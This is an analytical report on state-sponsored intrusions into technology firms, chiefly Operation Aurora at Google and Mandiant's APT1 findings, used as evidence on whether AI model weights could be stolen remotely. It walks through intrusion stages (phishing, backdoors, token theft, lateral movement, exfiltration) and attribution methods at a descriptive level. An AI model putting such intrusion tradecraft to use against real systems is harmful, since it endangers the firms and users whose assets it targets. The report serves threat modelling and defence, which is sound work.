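# State hacking of technology firms as evidence on remote theft of their most valuable assets

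## The question and how a remote intrusion works

In state hacking of technology firms, groups working for a government use computer networks to spy on, and occasionally sabotage, companies that make software, hardware and cloud services. Between 2009 and 2026, such groups broke into Google, Microsoft, the network-software maker SolarWinds and other firms. They often wanted email, but in several cases they sought things the firms guarded much more closely, such as source code and the secret keys that prove that a login or piece of software is genuine.

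Security specialists call such a possession a crown-jewel asset, because its theft would do the firm exceptional harm. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, uses the phrase for a cloud provider's signing keys in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The cases bear on whether a state can reach such an asset over the network without a recruited insider, meaning a person with authorised access who knowingly helps the attacker.

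### Why the question comes up for AI models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It said a thief would still need knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model. Running it cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or part of one).

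A thief could also strip out the safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts. The report identified no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so evidence has to come from what happened to other closely guarded assets. Concern about such theft is widespread. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets first for importance. The ranking reflects what informed people fear rather than how often theft happens, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security.

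A signing key is a few lines of text, while RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes. That size makes unauthorised copying of the weights easier to notice. But a company that sells access to its model around the clock can't keep the weights only in offline storage.

Weight theft is also distinct from distillation, in which a rival puts questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that US agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American models. The scale can be large. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to the Chinese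 firm Alibaba. RAND lists distillation among the ways to get at a model, but a distiller never touches the weight file and need not break into anything, so these episodes are not evidence of whether an intruder could steal the file.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

A remote intrusion is a break-in carried out over networks, without physical presence or knowing help from staff. Marlow, a firm invented here to illustrate the stages, sells payroll software and has three sets of machines. Staff use its corporate network for email, documents and other office work. Its build system turns source code into the software that Marlow ships. Its production environment runs the live payroll service for customers, and Marlow keeps it separate from the corporate network, as most firms do. Production also holds Marlow's signing key, the secret that makes customers' logins valid, so anyone who has the key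 can forge a login for any customer.

Every intrusion starts with access to one machine or account. The intruder may exploit a software flaw, sometimes a zero-day, which is a flaw that has no fix yet. The intruder may also use phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review from Google Cloud's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that exploited flaws opened 32% of intrusions in its 2025 investigations. The trade publication SecurityWeek puts phishing at 11% and stolen credentials at 9%. At Marlow, an engineer called Dana opens an attached document, and a flaw in her document reader lets the intruder's code run on her laptop.

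That code installs a backdoor, a small program that starts again whenever Dana restarts the laptop, which gives the intruder a foothold. The backdoor connects out to a server that the intruder rents, because firewalls mostly stop strangers from connecting inwards. The intruder can then run commands on Dana's laptop from another continent.

Next the intruder collects credentials, such as passwords or authentication tokens, which are often as useful. A token is a piece of signed data that proves to a service that a user has logged in. Dana's browser stores one so that she doesn't have to type her password at every click. The intruder copies the token and uses it from another computer. Because Dana has already entered her password and the code from her phone, the intruder may not need either.

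The intruder uses Dana's token to read her email and open the shared document store, where an old set of instructions contains a password for the build system. This kind of movement, from the first compromised machine or account to others inside the victim organization, is called lateral movement. From the build system, the intruder can copy Marlow's source code or slip code into the next release, which Marlow would then deliver to its own customers. The intruder also tries to get into production but fails, because the gateway there requires a small hardware key that Dana keeps on her key ring.

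The last two steps are collection, in which the intruder gathers the source code into an encrypted archive, and exfiltration, in which the intruder sends the data to an outside machine. Size starts to matter here because more data takes longer to send. The source code of a payroll program might take minutes, while a terabyte takes about 22 hours over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second.

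Most of these stage names come from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. Three Lockheed Martin staff, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), did much to develop the idea of treating an intrusion as a sequence. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* draws on the company's incidents from 2004 to 2010 and describes a "kill chain" of seven stages: researching the target, building the malicious file, delivering it, exploitation, installation, remote control and "actions on objectives". The last stage covers nearly everything the intruder did after getting control of Dana's laptop. They argue that the intruder has to get through all seven stages, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt, and they conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage.

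That is right about a single attempt but more doubtful about a campaign. Hutchins and his co-authors themselves describe intruders who keep trying and adjust after each failure. RAND adds that states build their tools once and use them many times, so another attempt takes few extra resources. Hutchins and his co-authors reply that reuse is also a weakness, because an intruder with a new zero-day but an old server can still trigger an alarm set for that server. This works where defenders have met the intruder before and kept good notes, but Marlow had done neither.

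Marlow learns of the theft four months later, when an outside researcher finds its source code on a rented server. The time between an intruder's first access and discovery is called the dwell time. Four months is ordinary for espionage, which had a median dwell time of 122 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, compared with 14 days for all intrusions.

### Whose account, and who knew

Marlow's logs show that Dana's account opened the source code, as they would if Dana had taken a bribe. Remote intruders very often end up using a real employee's account, because activity under a genuine name looks like normal work. (The 9% figure for stolen credentials doesn't contradict this, since it counts only how intruders first got in.) The use of an employee's account therefore doesn't show whether an insider helped.

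Dana is an unwitting employee because the attacker used her account and device without her knowledge. Her case counts as a remote intrusion, even if she made a mistake. If she had agreed to open the document for money, she would be a recruited insider, and the case would not count as a remote intrusion.

Some cases are harder to classify. An employee who gives in to extortion still knows what is happening, and so counts as a recruited insider. So does an operative who gets hired in order to steal, a method RAND calls candidate placement. North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false names count too, even though they may never enter the building. Other insiders steal for themselves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the US Justice Department's case against a Google employee whom it accused of taking AI trade secrets to start his own company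 in China. By that account, he was an insider whom no outside attacker had recruited.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest conclusion to draw from famous break-ins is that remote theft of a firm's most valuable assets is possible. One well-documented case can establish this, if investigators traced how the intruder got in and had good reason to rule out inside help. Readers can easily draw stronger conclusions from a series of break-ins than the cases support.

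The claim that such theft is common goes much further. Supporting it requires knowing roughly how many firms states have tried to steal from and how many attempts worked, and nobody outside the intelligence services has those numbers. The public list of cases is certainly too short. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The list is also skewed, because it includes only intrusions that were noticed and then disclosed.

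The claim that remote theft is likelier than insider theft is even harder to support. A list of remote intrusions can't support it, however long, because it leaves out insider cases. General arguments don't settle it either. Insiders start with valid credentials and knowledge of the systems, as the TrojAI report points out, so they don't need an elaborate break-in. But a remote intruder puts no agent at risk of arrest and can try again later. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but this doesn't mean they considered insiders a greater risk than remote intruders.

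Two published sets of ratings address related but different questions. RAND scored 38 routes to a model's weights from 1 to 5 for feasibility. Each score estimates whether a single operation would succeed against a technology company with average defences, not how often such operations occur, and a step that only brings the thief closer to the weights counts as success. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but its ratings cover attempts to tamper with models, not to steal them. It also acknowledges that these two categories overlap whenever an intelligence service recruits a company's staff.

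### What to look for in each case

Five facts about an intrusion decide how much it can contribute to any of these claims. Here they are for Marlow.

| Fact | At Marlow |
|---|---|
| Way in | A phishing document on an engineer's laptop |
| Asset reached | Source code; the intruder did not reach the signing key |
| Barrier that held or failed | The build system's password failed; the hardware key at the production gateway held |
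| Evidence for or against inside help | The backdoor on Dana's laptop explains the activity on her account |
| Discoverer | An outside researcher, after four months |

The inside-help row needs the most care. A company's silence about insiders is weak evidence that there were none. It is much stronger when investigators have found the backdoor and the copied token, because these explain how the intruder succeeded without help. If nobody ever establishes how an asset was taken, an insider remains possible, even when nothing points to one.

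Who discovers a theft matters because a firm that learns of it from someone else might well have remained unaware otherwise. SecurityWeek reports that an outside party alerted the victim in 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases.

### How investigators attribute an intrusion to a state

A state intruder is a hacking group that governments or investigators judge to be working for a state or on its behalf. They make that judgement in two steps, and the second is usually less certain.

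The first step is to group related intrusions. Investigators collect indicators such as internet addresses, the digital fingerprints of malicious files, and habits like the order in which an intruder does things. Hutchins and his co-authors observe that intruders have to reuse tools and servers to keep costs down, which lets investigators link one break-in to another. The security company TrendAI describes giving such a cluster a temporary name at first, and a permanent one only after enough evidence has built up. Its analysts give some clues more weight than others because groups share servers and plant false evidence to shift blame.

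The second step is to link the group to a government. Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, writes that this draws on technical forensics, human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics. In his view, some factual uncertainty always remains, and naming the party ultimately responsible is also a legal and political act. Outsiders can seldom check the result. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that governments mention evidence in only some of their official public attributions, and say how confident they are in only a few.

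When investigators state a level of confidence, the terms have roughly the same meaning across reports. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts the US intelligence scale, defines "high confidence" as sound argument, consistent reporting from several good sources and few gaps, which is still short of proof. Sometimes a government goes further and brings charges, as the United States did after Mandiant's 2013 report on the Chinese group APT1. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes that this attribution took years.

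Hedges about who was behind an attack are easily lost in retelling. In September 2026 Anthropic described a hacking group whose methods were "consistent with" those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-based group. The Straits Times article kept that wording, but the machine-written summary above it named Midnight Blizzard as the culprit without qualification.

If investigators blame the wrong government, the intrusion still shows that remote theft is possible, because someone got in over the network and took the material. The mistake matters more to claims about how often states do this or which states can.

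## Operation Aurora: source code and login systems at Google, 2009–2010

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that an attack from China had reached its corporate network the month before and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. Researchers soon found similar break-ins at dozens of other companies. According to the Benton Institute's *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show*, the security company McAfee called the campaign Operation Aurora because it believed the hackers used that name.

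Google did not say what the intruders stole. The usual account, which comes from anonymous sources, is that they copied the source code for Google's user login system.

### From a chat message to the source code

The most detailed description of the break-in comes from one person with direct knowledge of Google's investigation, who spoke to The New York Times anonymously. Markoff (2010), in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, reported that the attack began with a single instant message to a Google employee in China, who clicked a link to a web page that infected the computer.

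According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, code in such a page exploited a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser that let the attackers run commands on the visitor's computer. The commands downloaded a program that installed a backdoor, through which the attackers could view, create and change information on the machine.

Even before Microsoft had a fix, a Windows feature called Data Execution Prevention protected some users by blocking the only version of the attack then known. Internet Explorer 8 turned the feature on by default, but users of version 7 had to turn it on themselves.

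Markoff's source said the intruders used the computer in China to get into the computers of a critical group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California. They then took control of the central repository for the developers' source code. The article describes this last step only as "a set of sophisticated techniques", and it doesn't explain how the intruders got from one office to the other.

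Break-ins at other companies suggest how they may have done it. The security firm iSEC Partners investigated several of these, and its partner Alex Stamos described the common pattern in *"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (February 2010). In his account, the intruders targeted Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds the accounts and passwords of everyone on a corporate Windows network. On an infected machine, they planted software that waited for a network administrator to use the machine, then captured a scrambled version of the administrator's password. With that they could copy the whole password database and crack more passwords on their own computers. Finally, they signed in through the company's VPN, the gateway for staff who work remotely, or created a fake user there. Stamos doesn't name the victims, so his account suggests what may have happened at Google but isn't evidence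 that it did.

By Markoff's account, the intruders stole the login software in less than two days. They seemed to know the names of the developers they were targeting. They had access to Moma, an internal directory that describes what each Google employee works on, and may have found the names there. They sent the stolen software to computers owned by Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas. It is not publicly known where the software went next.

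People who studied the attacks disagreed about how much skill they took. The Benton Institute's summary quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a McAfee researcher, who called the attacks highly sophisticated and cited nearly a dozen pieces of malware and several levels of encryption. Stamos found none of the techniques especially novel and was more impressed by the intruders' patience. SiliconANGLE's *Were the Google Hackers Really Elite Chinese Commandos?* (2010) reported a suggestion that the intruders might have been amateurs. If Stamos is right, the case is more worrying, since many groups could learn ordinary techniques. All the victims Stamos worked with had company-wide antivirus software, which stopped neither the first infection nor what followed.

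### The weaknesses in Perforce

Google kept source code in Perforce, a commercial program that stores every version of a company's code and lets many engineers work on it at once. In March 2010 McAfee published a paper on Perforce's weaknesses. The trade magazine CIO reported that Perforce sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. It also ran with more privileges than it needed, which gave an attacker another way to exploit the machine it ran on. Dark Reading's *McAfee Launches Vulnerability Detection And Response Group* reported that McAfee's list of faults in products of this kind included login cookies that an intruder could forge.

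Evidence from 2010 suggests that the intruders did not use these flaws, although CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, a later summary from a software-industry foundation, says they "most likely" did. Perforce (2010) replied that McAfee had tested a free version meant for trials and casual use, which came with its security switched off, and had not determined that the flaws played a part. By Perforce's reading of McAfee's paper, the intruders used the browser exploit to pose as legitimate users and then accessed Perforce as those users.

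Perforce had a product to defend, but Stamos, who had worked on the break-ins on the victims' behalf, told CIO much the same. He said the intruders didn't need to break into any source-code system because they controlled engineers' computers that already had access.

He thought the bigger problem was how much the intruders could reach from a few machines, since most engineers had access to far more than they needed. According to a Google employee's paper cited by CIO, 8,000 engineers had access to one Perforce server, which held about 600 gigabytes. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, similarly said the hackers had targeted a small number of employees with control over the source-code systems, according to GigaLaw's *Google's Chinese Hackers Stole Source Code, Firm Says* (2010). Fixing Perforce would have done little to stop an intruder already using one of those employees' computers.

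According to *'Google' Hackers Alter Source Code?* (2010), McAfee warned that the intruders could have used the same access to change code as well as copy it, which would have left every customer who installed the software open to attack. McAfee did not report that the intruders had changed any code.

### What was taken

In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, confirmed the theft of intellectual property but did not describe it. He added that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers appeared to have reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the text of any email.

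Drummond also disclosed that, separately from the attack on Google, outsiders had routinely read the Gmail accounts of dozens of advocates for human rights in China. He blamed phishing or malicious software on the users' own computers and said that no breach of Google was involved. *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) describes one case. Someone had entered the account of Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old Tibetan activist at Stanford, but Google found no malicious software on the laptop she lent the company.

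Three months later, Markoff's article cited a source who said that the intruders had stolen the source code of Gaia, the login system that lets people sign in once with a password and then use nearly all of Google's services. They did not appear to have taken the passwords of Gmail users. Source code shows how a login system checks passwords, but it does not reveal anyone's password. Neither Google's statement nor Markoff's article mentions the theft of signing keys, which would have let the intruders forge logins directly.

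Source code is still useful to an intruder, who can search it for mistakes that its programmers missed. Kurtz told Markoff that a repository of unfixed bugs was "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow". Other experts worried that the intruders had meant to plant a back door in Gaia that Google would then install in its own data centres, though they thought this would have been very difficult once Google knew of the theft. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* argued that some risk would remain unless Google rewrote Gaia completely, and that a complete rewrite was very unlikely.

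The Wall Street Journal published a similar story at almost the same time. *Google Attackers Gained Access to Computer Code* (Worthen and Vascellaro, 2010) cited "a person familiar with the matter", who said that the attackers had gained access to the login code and had breached a repository that also held code for Google's online applications. This second report adds some support, but both newspapers may have spoken to the same person. Google's executives declined to comment on the new details.

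### The other victims

Google said in its January statement that "at least twenty" other large companies had been targets, in fields from finance to chemicals. Within two days, Helft and Markoff reported that independent researchers had counted at least 34. In February, Stamos wrote that Google had notified over 30 other companies and that later investigations had found more than a hundred possible targets. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives the number as "more than two dozen", but in one place this includes Google, and in another it excludes Google and four other companies that the board names.

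The counts differ partly because Google gave a minimum while its investigation was still going on. They also cover different things, since a company that received a malicious link was a target but may have lost nothing.

It was also hard to tell which break-ins were related. Adobe said it had been attacked but didn't know whether the attack was connected to the one on Google. A person with knowledge of Yahoo's position told Helft and Markoff that Yahoo did not think it had faced the same attack. Yet the board's list includes both Yahoo and Adobe, along with Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley. Other lists add Intel, Symantec, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks. People who investigated the other break-ins told Markoff that those break-ins differed significantly, for instance in the software the intruders used. At one Silicon Valley company, traces of the intruders went back more than two years.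 Stamos could not say how closely the attackers of the hundred possible targets were related to those who attacked Google.

Most of the targeted companies never identified themselves publicly, so outsiders could not determine how many there were. The number adds little to the evidence on remote theft, because Google's is the only case with an account of how the intruders got in and what they reached.

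### Whether staff in China helped

On 18 January 2010 several news organisations reported that Google was looking for accomplices among its own staff. The Independent's *Google probing possible inside help on attack* (2010), a Reuters story, cited two people familiar with the situation who said that employees at Google's China office might have helped the attackers. CNET's *Google China insiders may have helped with attack* (2010) said its own sources had described the same inquiry the week before, without giving details.

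Chinese media reported that some Google employees lost access to the company's internal networks after 13 January and that others were put on leave or moved to different offices. *Google suspects hacking by China staff* (2010), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, says that some of the roughly 700 employees in China lost access and were to remain without it for as long as the investigation lasted.

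Google replied that it did not comment on "rumour and speculation" and that its investigation was continuing, but it issued no denial. When its January statement said that employees in China had no "knowledge or involvement", it was referring to the decision to reconsider Google's business in the country, not to the attack.

The reported measures don't show that Google had found an accomplice. Branigan (2010), in *Google investigates China staff over cyber attack*, wrote that the inquiry into staff was thought to be routine. Stamos found that many of the companies had a large share of their infected computers in an overseas office, where staff had clicked on links from chat and social networks. Such a company has good reason to disconnect the office even if it trusts everyone there.

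The best argument that an insider was involved is that the intruders knew whom to target. Security analysts told Reuters that this knowledge was the sophisticated part of the attack, not the malicious software. The intruders could have gotten the names from an accomplice, or from the Moma directory if they reached it before choosing their targets. No public account gives the order of these events.

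In April Markoff's source said that the employee in China had let the intruders in "inadvertently". On that account, the case counts as a remote intrusion. But the claim comes from one anonymous source and concerns one employee, and Google does not appear to have announced what its inquiry found. Nobody has publicly proved or ruled out the allegation of inside help at Google, though the technical account makes sense without it.

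### What the intruders wanted, and who they were

Much better evidence about the group's aims appeared 14 years later, when Google briefed the Cyber Safety Review Board. According to the board, the group behind Aurora tried to learn where organisations keep the source code for account logins and which engineers work on it. It also wanted to know how organisations deploy their login systems, and where and how they manage the cryptographic keys for login cookies, the tokens that keep a user signed in.

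An intruder who knew all this would know how to forge logins. The code shows what a valid token looks like, and a thief needs to know where the keys are in order to sign one. This may also connect the two parts of Google's 2010 statement. Drummond named activists' email as a goal, and the board says that the group has forged tokens to get into the email of specific people. The intruders could have stolen the login code to help them read activists' email.

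The board's description closely matches the anonymous account about Gaia and is based on a named company's briefing, so it makes that account more believable. It does not confirm the account, because it describes the group's conduct towards "organizations" in general, and the board does not say that the intruders took Gaia's source code in 2009.

In 2010 Google said that the attack came from China but did not accuse the Chinese government. Markoff reported that investigators had traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese campuses but acknowledged that they might have originated elsewhere. An analysis published by Sophos traced an unusual error-checking routine in Hydraq, the backdoor used in the attacks, to a Chinese-language paper that was almost unknown outside China. The routine is a clue to who wrote the code, but not to who ordered its use. Google's threat analysts later linked the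 Aurora group to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558, the Chinese group behind the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, and to the 2011 theft at the security company RSA.

### How much rests on unnamed sources

The five facts that matter in each case have very uneven support here.

| Fact | At Google | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A link in a chat message, then a browser zero-day | One unnamed person for the message; McAfee for the flaw |
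| Asset reached | Intellectual property, reportedly the source code of Gaia | Google for the theft; unnamed people for Gaia |
| Barrier that held or failed | Access to the repository failed, because developers' computers already had it | One unnamed person; Stamos for the attacks in general |
| Evidence for or against inside help | An inquiry in January; an "inadvertent" click in April | Unnamed people both times |
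| Discoverer | Google itself, in mid-December 2009 | Google |

The evidence that the intruders reached something as valuable as the login system depends on Markoff's source. So do the claim that the raid was short and the best reason to think that the employee in China was innocent. Independently of that source, it is on record that intruders attacked Google's corporate systems and stole intellectual property, and that Google noticed without being told by an outsider.

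The source's account is specific and consistent with Google's later briefing, and there is no particular sign that it is wrong. But Aurora is strong evidence only that a state-linked group could steal valuable property from Google remotely. It is moderate evidence that the group took one of Google's most valuable assets. Even if the Gaia story is entirely correct, many engineers needed to use the stolen asset every day, and an asset that only a handful of people can access would be harder to steal.

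### What the case changed

Aurora persuaded many companies outside government and defence that foreign intelligence services might be interested in them. In *Revealed*, a paper for McAfee, Alperovitch wrote that customers around the world had often asked him since Aurora whether they should worry about such intrusions, and that he almost always answered "absolutely". McAfee sold protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to say so. But Stamos also wrote that small and medium-sized firms now faced the kind of attacker that had previously targeted defence contractors and large software vendors. He doubted that even most Fortune 500 companies could assemble a team skilled enough to respond.

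His second lesson was that security teams had concentrated on production systems, while attackers had learned to get in through ordinary employees' computers. He advised companies to collect their logs in one place, because the victims that responded best had used central logs to trace the intruders. He also advised them to limit what overseas offices could access and to require a smartcard for the most powerful administrator accounts.

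Within hours of its announcement, Markoff reports, Google said it would activate a new layer of encryption for Gmail, and it later tightened security at its data centres. A much larger project, BeyondCorp, ended the practice of trusting computers because they were on the company's internal network. Ward (2014) explains in *BeyondCorp* that firewalls leave a company exposed because an attacker who gets past them has relatively easy access to everything behind them. In *BeyondCorp brings software defined network security to Google* (2017), Heather Adkins, then Google's director of security, compares the old design to a castle or a bonbon, with the good things inside a strong outer wall.

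Under BeyondCorp, Google's staff reach internal applications over the internet, and access depends on the user and the device. Rory Ward, who worked on the project, said in 2017 that it had taken six years so far, which puts its start at around 2011. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page that may not be Google's own, traces the project directly to Aurora. The general name for this approach is "Zero Trust", and the Cyber Safety Review Board supports the connection by listing Google's Zero Trust networks among the company's responses to the 2009 attacks.

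The same list, for which the board's source is Google, also includes changes to the login system. Google now tries to record each token in a database when it issues one. It can then reject a forged token that has a valid signature but no database entry, which makes a stolen signing key much less useful to a thief. Google also replaces its keys automatically where it can, so a stolen key works for less time. Staff need a physical security key as well as a password to reach these systems.

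BeyondCorp would probably have made the middle stage of the Aurora intrusion harder, because an infected computer in China would no longer have had a privileged position from which to reach developers in California. It would have helped less with the last stage, when the intruders worked from the developers' own computers, because an intruder who controls a genuine machine with a genuine user logged in can still pass checks on the user and device. Stamos's complaint that engineers could open far more than they needed calls for a different remedy, restricting what each person can do after logging in.

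In July 2026 Google announced a successor that attempts this. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe a system that decides whether to allow each action a person or an AI agent takes on each resource, instead of granting access to a whole application. It can consider what the user is supposed to be working on, and can require further proof or cut off access when something looks wrong. They say that early versions have improved detection of misused access and protection of intellectual property, but give no figures.

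## APT1: years of remote theft at 141 companies, 2006–2014

In February 2013 Mandiant, then still an independent firm, published *APT1*, a much larger public record than the one for Aurora. The report describes one group's intrusions at 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. Mandiant labelled the group APT1, where APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled intruders who keep their access for a long time.

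Mandiant attributed APT1 to Unit 61398, a Shanghai-based unit of the Chinese army's signals-intelligence department. It attributed Aurora to a different group, so the two cases are separate evidence.

Mandiant's investigators worked inside victims' networks and watched the intruders operate computers they had hijacked elsewhere. McWhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, lists videos of the group's activity among the material Mandiant released. The technical account therefore rests on firmer evidence than any public account of Aurora.

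### From an email to an archive

The group usually began with spear phishing, which is phishing written for a particular recipient. It opened free webmail accounts in the names of people the recipient knew, such as a colleague or the company's lawyer. In April 2012 it sent Mandiant's staff an email about a press release, using their chief executive's name. Nobody clicked the link. When someone at another target replied that they weren't sure the message was genuine and hadn't opened the file, one of the intruders wrote back "It's legit" within 20 minutes.

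The link or attachment usually led to a ZIP file containing a disguised program. One program's name seemed to end in ".pdf", but its real ending, ".exe", came after 119 spaces. Opening the program installed a small backdoor, which fetched a web page from a server the group controlled and read commands hidden in the page's code. Early versions read the commands from comments, the parts of a page's code that browsers don't display, which is why some security companies call the group Comment Crew.

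The intruders could use this backdoor to install a fuller one that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. They then copied scrambled passwords from the machine, using tools that anyone could download. Once they had working credentials, they ran commands on other machines with Microsoft tools that administrators also use, so their activity was hard to notice. Mandiant found that the group differed little from other intruders in these middle stages.

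To keep their access, the intruders installed more backdoors on other machines. Where a company's VPN required only a password, they also signed in as employees. They packed the files they wanted into password-protected archives with RAR, a common compression program, and often split large archives into pieces. One of their scripts set the piece size at 200 megabytes. They sent the archives out through a backdoor or by ordinary file transfer, then deleted them from the victim's machines.

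APT1 had two programs of its own for stealing email. One could copy just the messages from a chosen range of dates, and in one case an intruder returned once a week for four weeks to collect the previous week's mail.

The intruders rarely connected to a victim directly from Shanghai. They first broke into other organisations' computers, many of them in the United States, and connected through those, so a company would have gained little by blocking every Chinese internet address.

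### What the numbers cover

Mandiant's main figures have different bases, and some are much firmer than others.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 141 victims | Intrusions that Mandiant confirmed itself; a few victims are public bodies, not companies |
| 356 days of access on average | 91 of the 141 victims |
| 1,764 days of access at the longest | One victim, and a minimum |
| 6.5 terabytes stolen | One victim over ten months, measured after compression |
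| At least 17 new victims in January 2011 | The earliest known activity at each, across ten industries |
| "Hundreds of terabytes" in all | Mandiant's estimate |

The 356-day average leaves out 50 victims because the group was still active there or Mandiant couldn't tell when its activity had stopped. Some of those intrusions may have been among the longest. Records of the early part of many intrusions were also lost, so the true average could well be higher. The intruders were not active every day they had access. Intrusions of this length were not unusual at the time. An edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* from the same period gives a median of 416 days before detection.

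The theft of 6.5 terabytes in ten months averages about 21 gigabytes a day, or a little over a hundred of the 200-megabyte pieces. Spread evenly, that is 2 megabits per second, a fiftieth of the capacity of a 100-megabit connection. Mandiant doesn't give the daily pattern, and the transfers may have come in bursts. But the total is in the range that RAND gives for the weights of a frontier model, and its size did not prevent the theft at this company.

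The total for all victims is much less certain. Even 200 terabytes would average 1.4 terabytes for each of the 141 victims. Mandiant acknowledges that it often couldn't estimate what a victim had lost, because the archives were gone and network monitoring had rarely recorded the transfers. Some victims also cared more about restoring their security than about learning what the intruders had taken.

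The group compromised 17 new victims in January 2011, more than one every two days, while still stealing from earlier victims. Mandiant also saw the number of newly compromised organisations rise from year to year, but it cautions that its own growth may explain the increase.

### The technology firms

Information technology had the most victims of any sector. Mandiant shows the number only as a bar in a chart. Defense Daily's *Aerospace Among Industries Targeted by Chinese Cyber Attacks, Mandiant Says* puts the bar at "about 18 or 19", or roughly 13% of the total. Telecommunications and electronics companies are in separate categories, so a broader definition of a technology firm would raise the number.

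There is no public account of what these 18 or 19 firms lost. Mandiant's list of what the group stole covers all its victims together and includes system designs, test results, manufacturing processes, business plans, executives' emails, passwords and descriptions of networks. It does not include source code or signing keys. One technology supplier, Telvent Canada, can be identified. It served the energy industry, and the journalist Brian Krebs reported the break-in there in September 2012. Mandiant recognised the group's tools and servers in that case but doesn't say what the intruders took.

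The report shows that the group stole a large volume of data, but not that it reached the best-guarded asset at any of its victims. Mandiant doesn't say which of the stolen files the victims valued most or how those files were protected. A company's most valuable asset may be a manufacturing process stored on a file server that many employees can open.

The report's best example of a damaging theft has the same limit. For two and a half years from 2008, the group repeatedly read the email of a company's chief executive and chief lawyer. According to press reports, China negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities during that time, though Mandiant concedes that this may be a coincidence. The emails were clearly sensitive, but executives' mailboxes are on the ordinary corporate network, and a stolen password may be enough to open one.

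### The indictment of five officers

In May 2014 the United States brought its first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* announced that a grand jury in Pennsylvania had indicted five Chinese military officers on charges of hacking six American organizations in nuclear power, metals and solar products. AIST's *U.S. Charges Chinese Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations, Labor Organization* (2014), a steel-industry notice, names U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies and the United Steelworkers union among the six.

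The allegations about U.S. Steel resemble the early stages of the intrusions Mandiant described. In 2010 the company was involved in trade cases with Chinese steelmakers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that an officer named Sun sent spear-phishing emails to employees shortly before a preliminary ruling in one of the cases. Some of the recipients worked in a division connected with that case, and some of the emails installed malicious software. Three days later, according to the department, an officer named Wang stole a list of the company's computers, including those that controlled entry to its buildings, and began looking for vulnerable servers among them.

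The officers allegedly took more valuable material elsewhere. *DOJ Charges Chinese Military Hackers For Cybercrimes* (Today's General Counsel, 2014) mentions design information for a type of nuclear power plant and an American solar firm's cost and pricing data. The plant design may have been one of its owner's most valuable assets, but that alone wouldn't show that the owner guarded it closely.

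No court has yet tested the allegations in the indictment. Even if they are all true, they add little evidence about how well technology firms protected their assets, because most of these victims were industrial companies, one was a union, and none was in the software or online services business.

China rejected the charges, summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*).

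### Whether the group was Unit 61398

Mandiant traced the group to Shanghai through its logins. Over two years it recorded 1,905 remote logins to computers the group used for its attacks. They came from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them Chinese and nearly all of those in four Shanghai networks. In 97% of the logins, the intruder's keyboard was set to Simplified Chinese. Two of the networks appeared to serve Pudong, the district where Unit 61398 has its headquarters.

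Mandiant then compared the group with the unit. Unit 61398 required its staff to know English and trained them in computer network operations, and the state-owned China Telecom had supplied it with special fibre-optic lines. At least one intruder often used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant interpreted as an abbreviation of the Chinese for "2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section". Unit 61398 is the cover name of the 2nd Bureau. Mandiant concluded that the group was either the unit or a secret organisation doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

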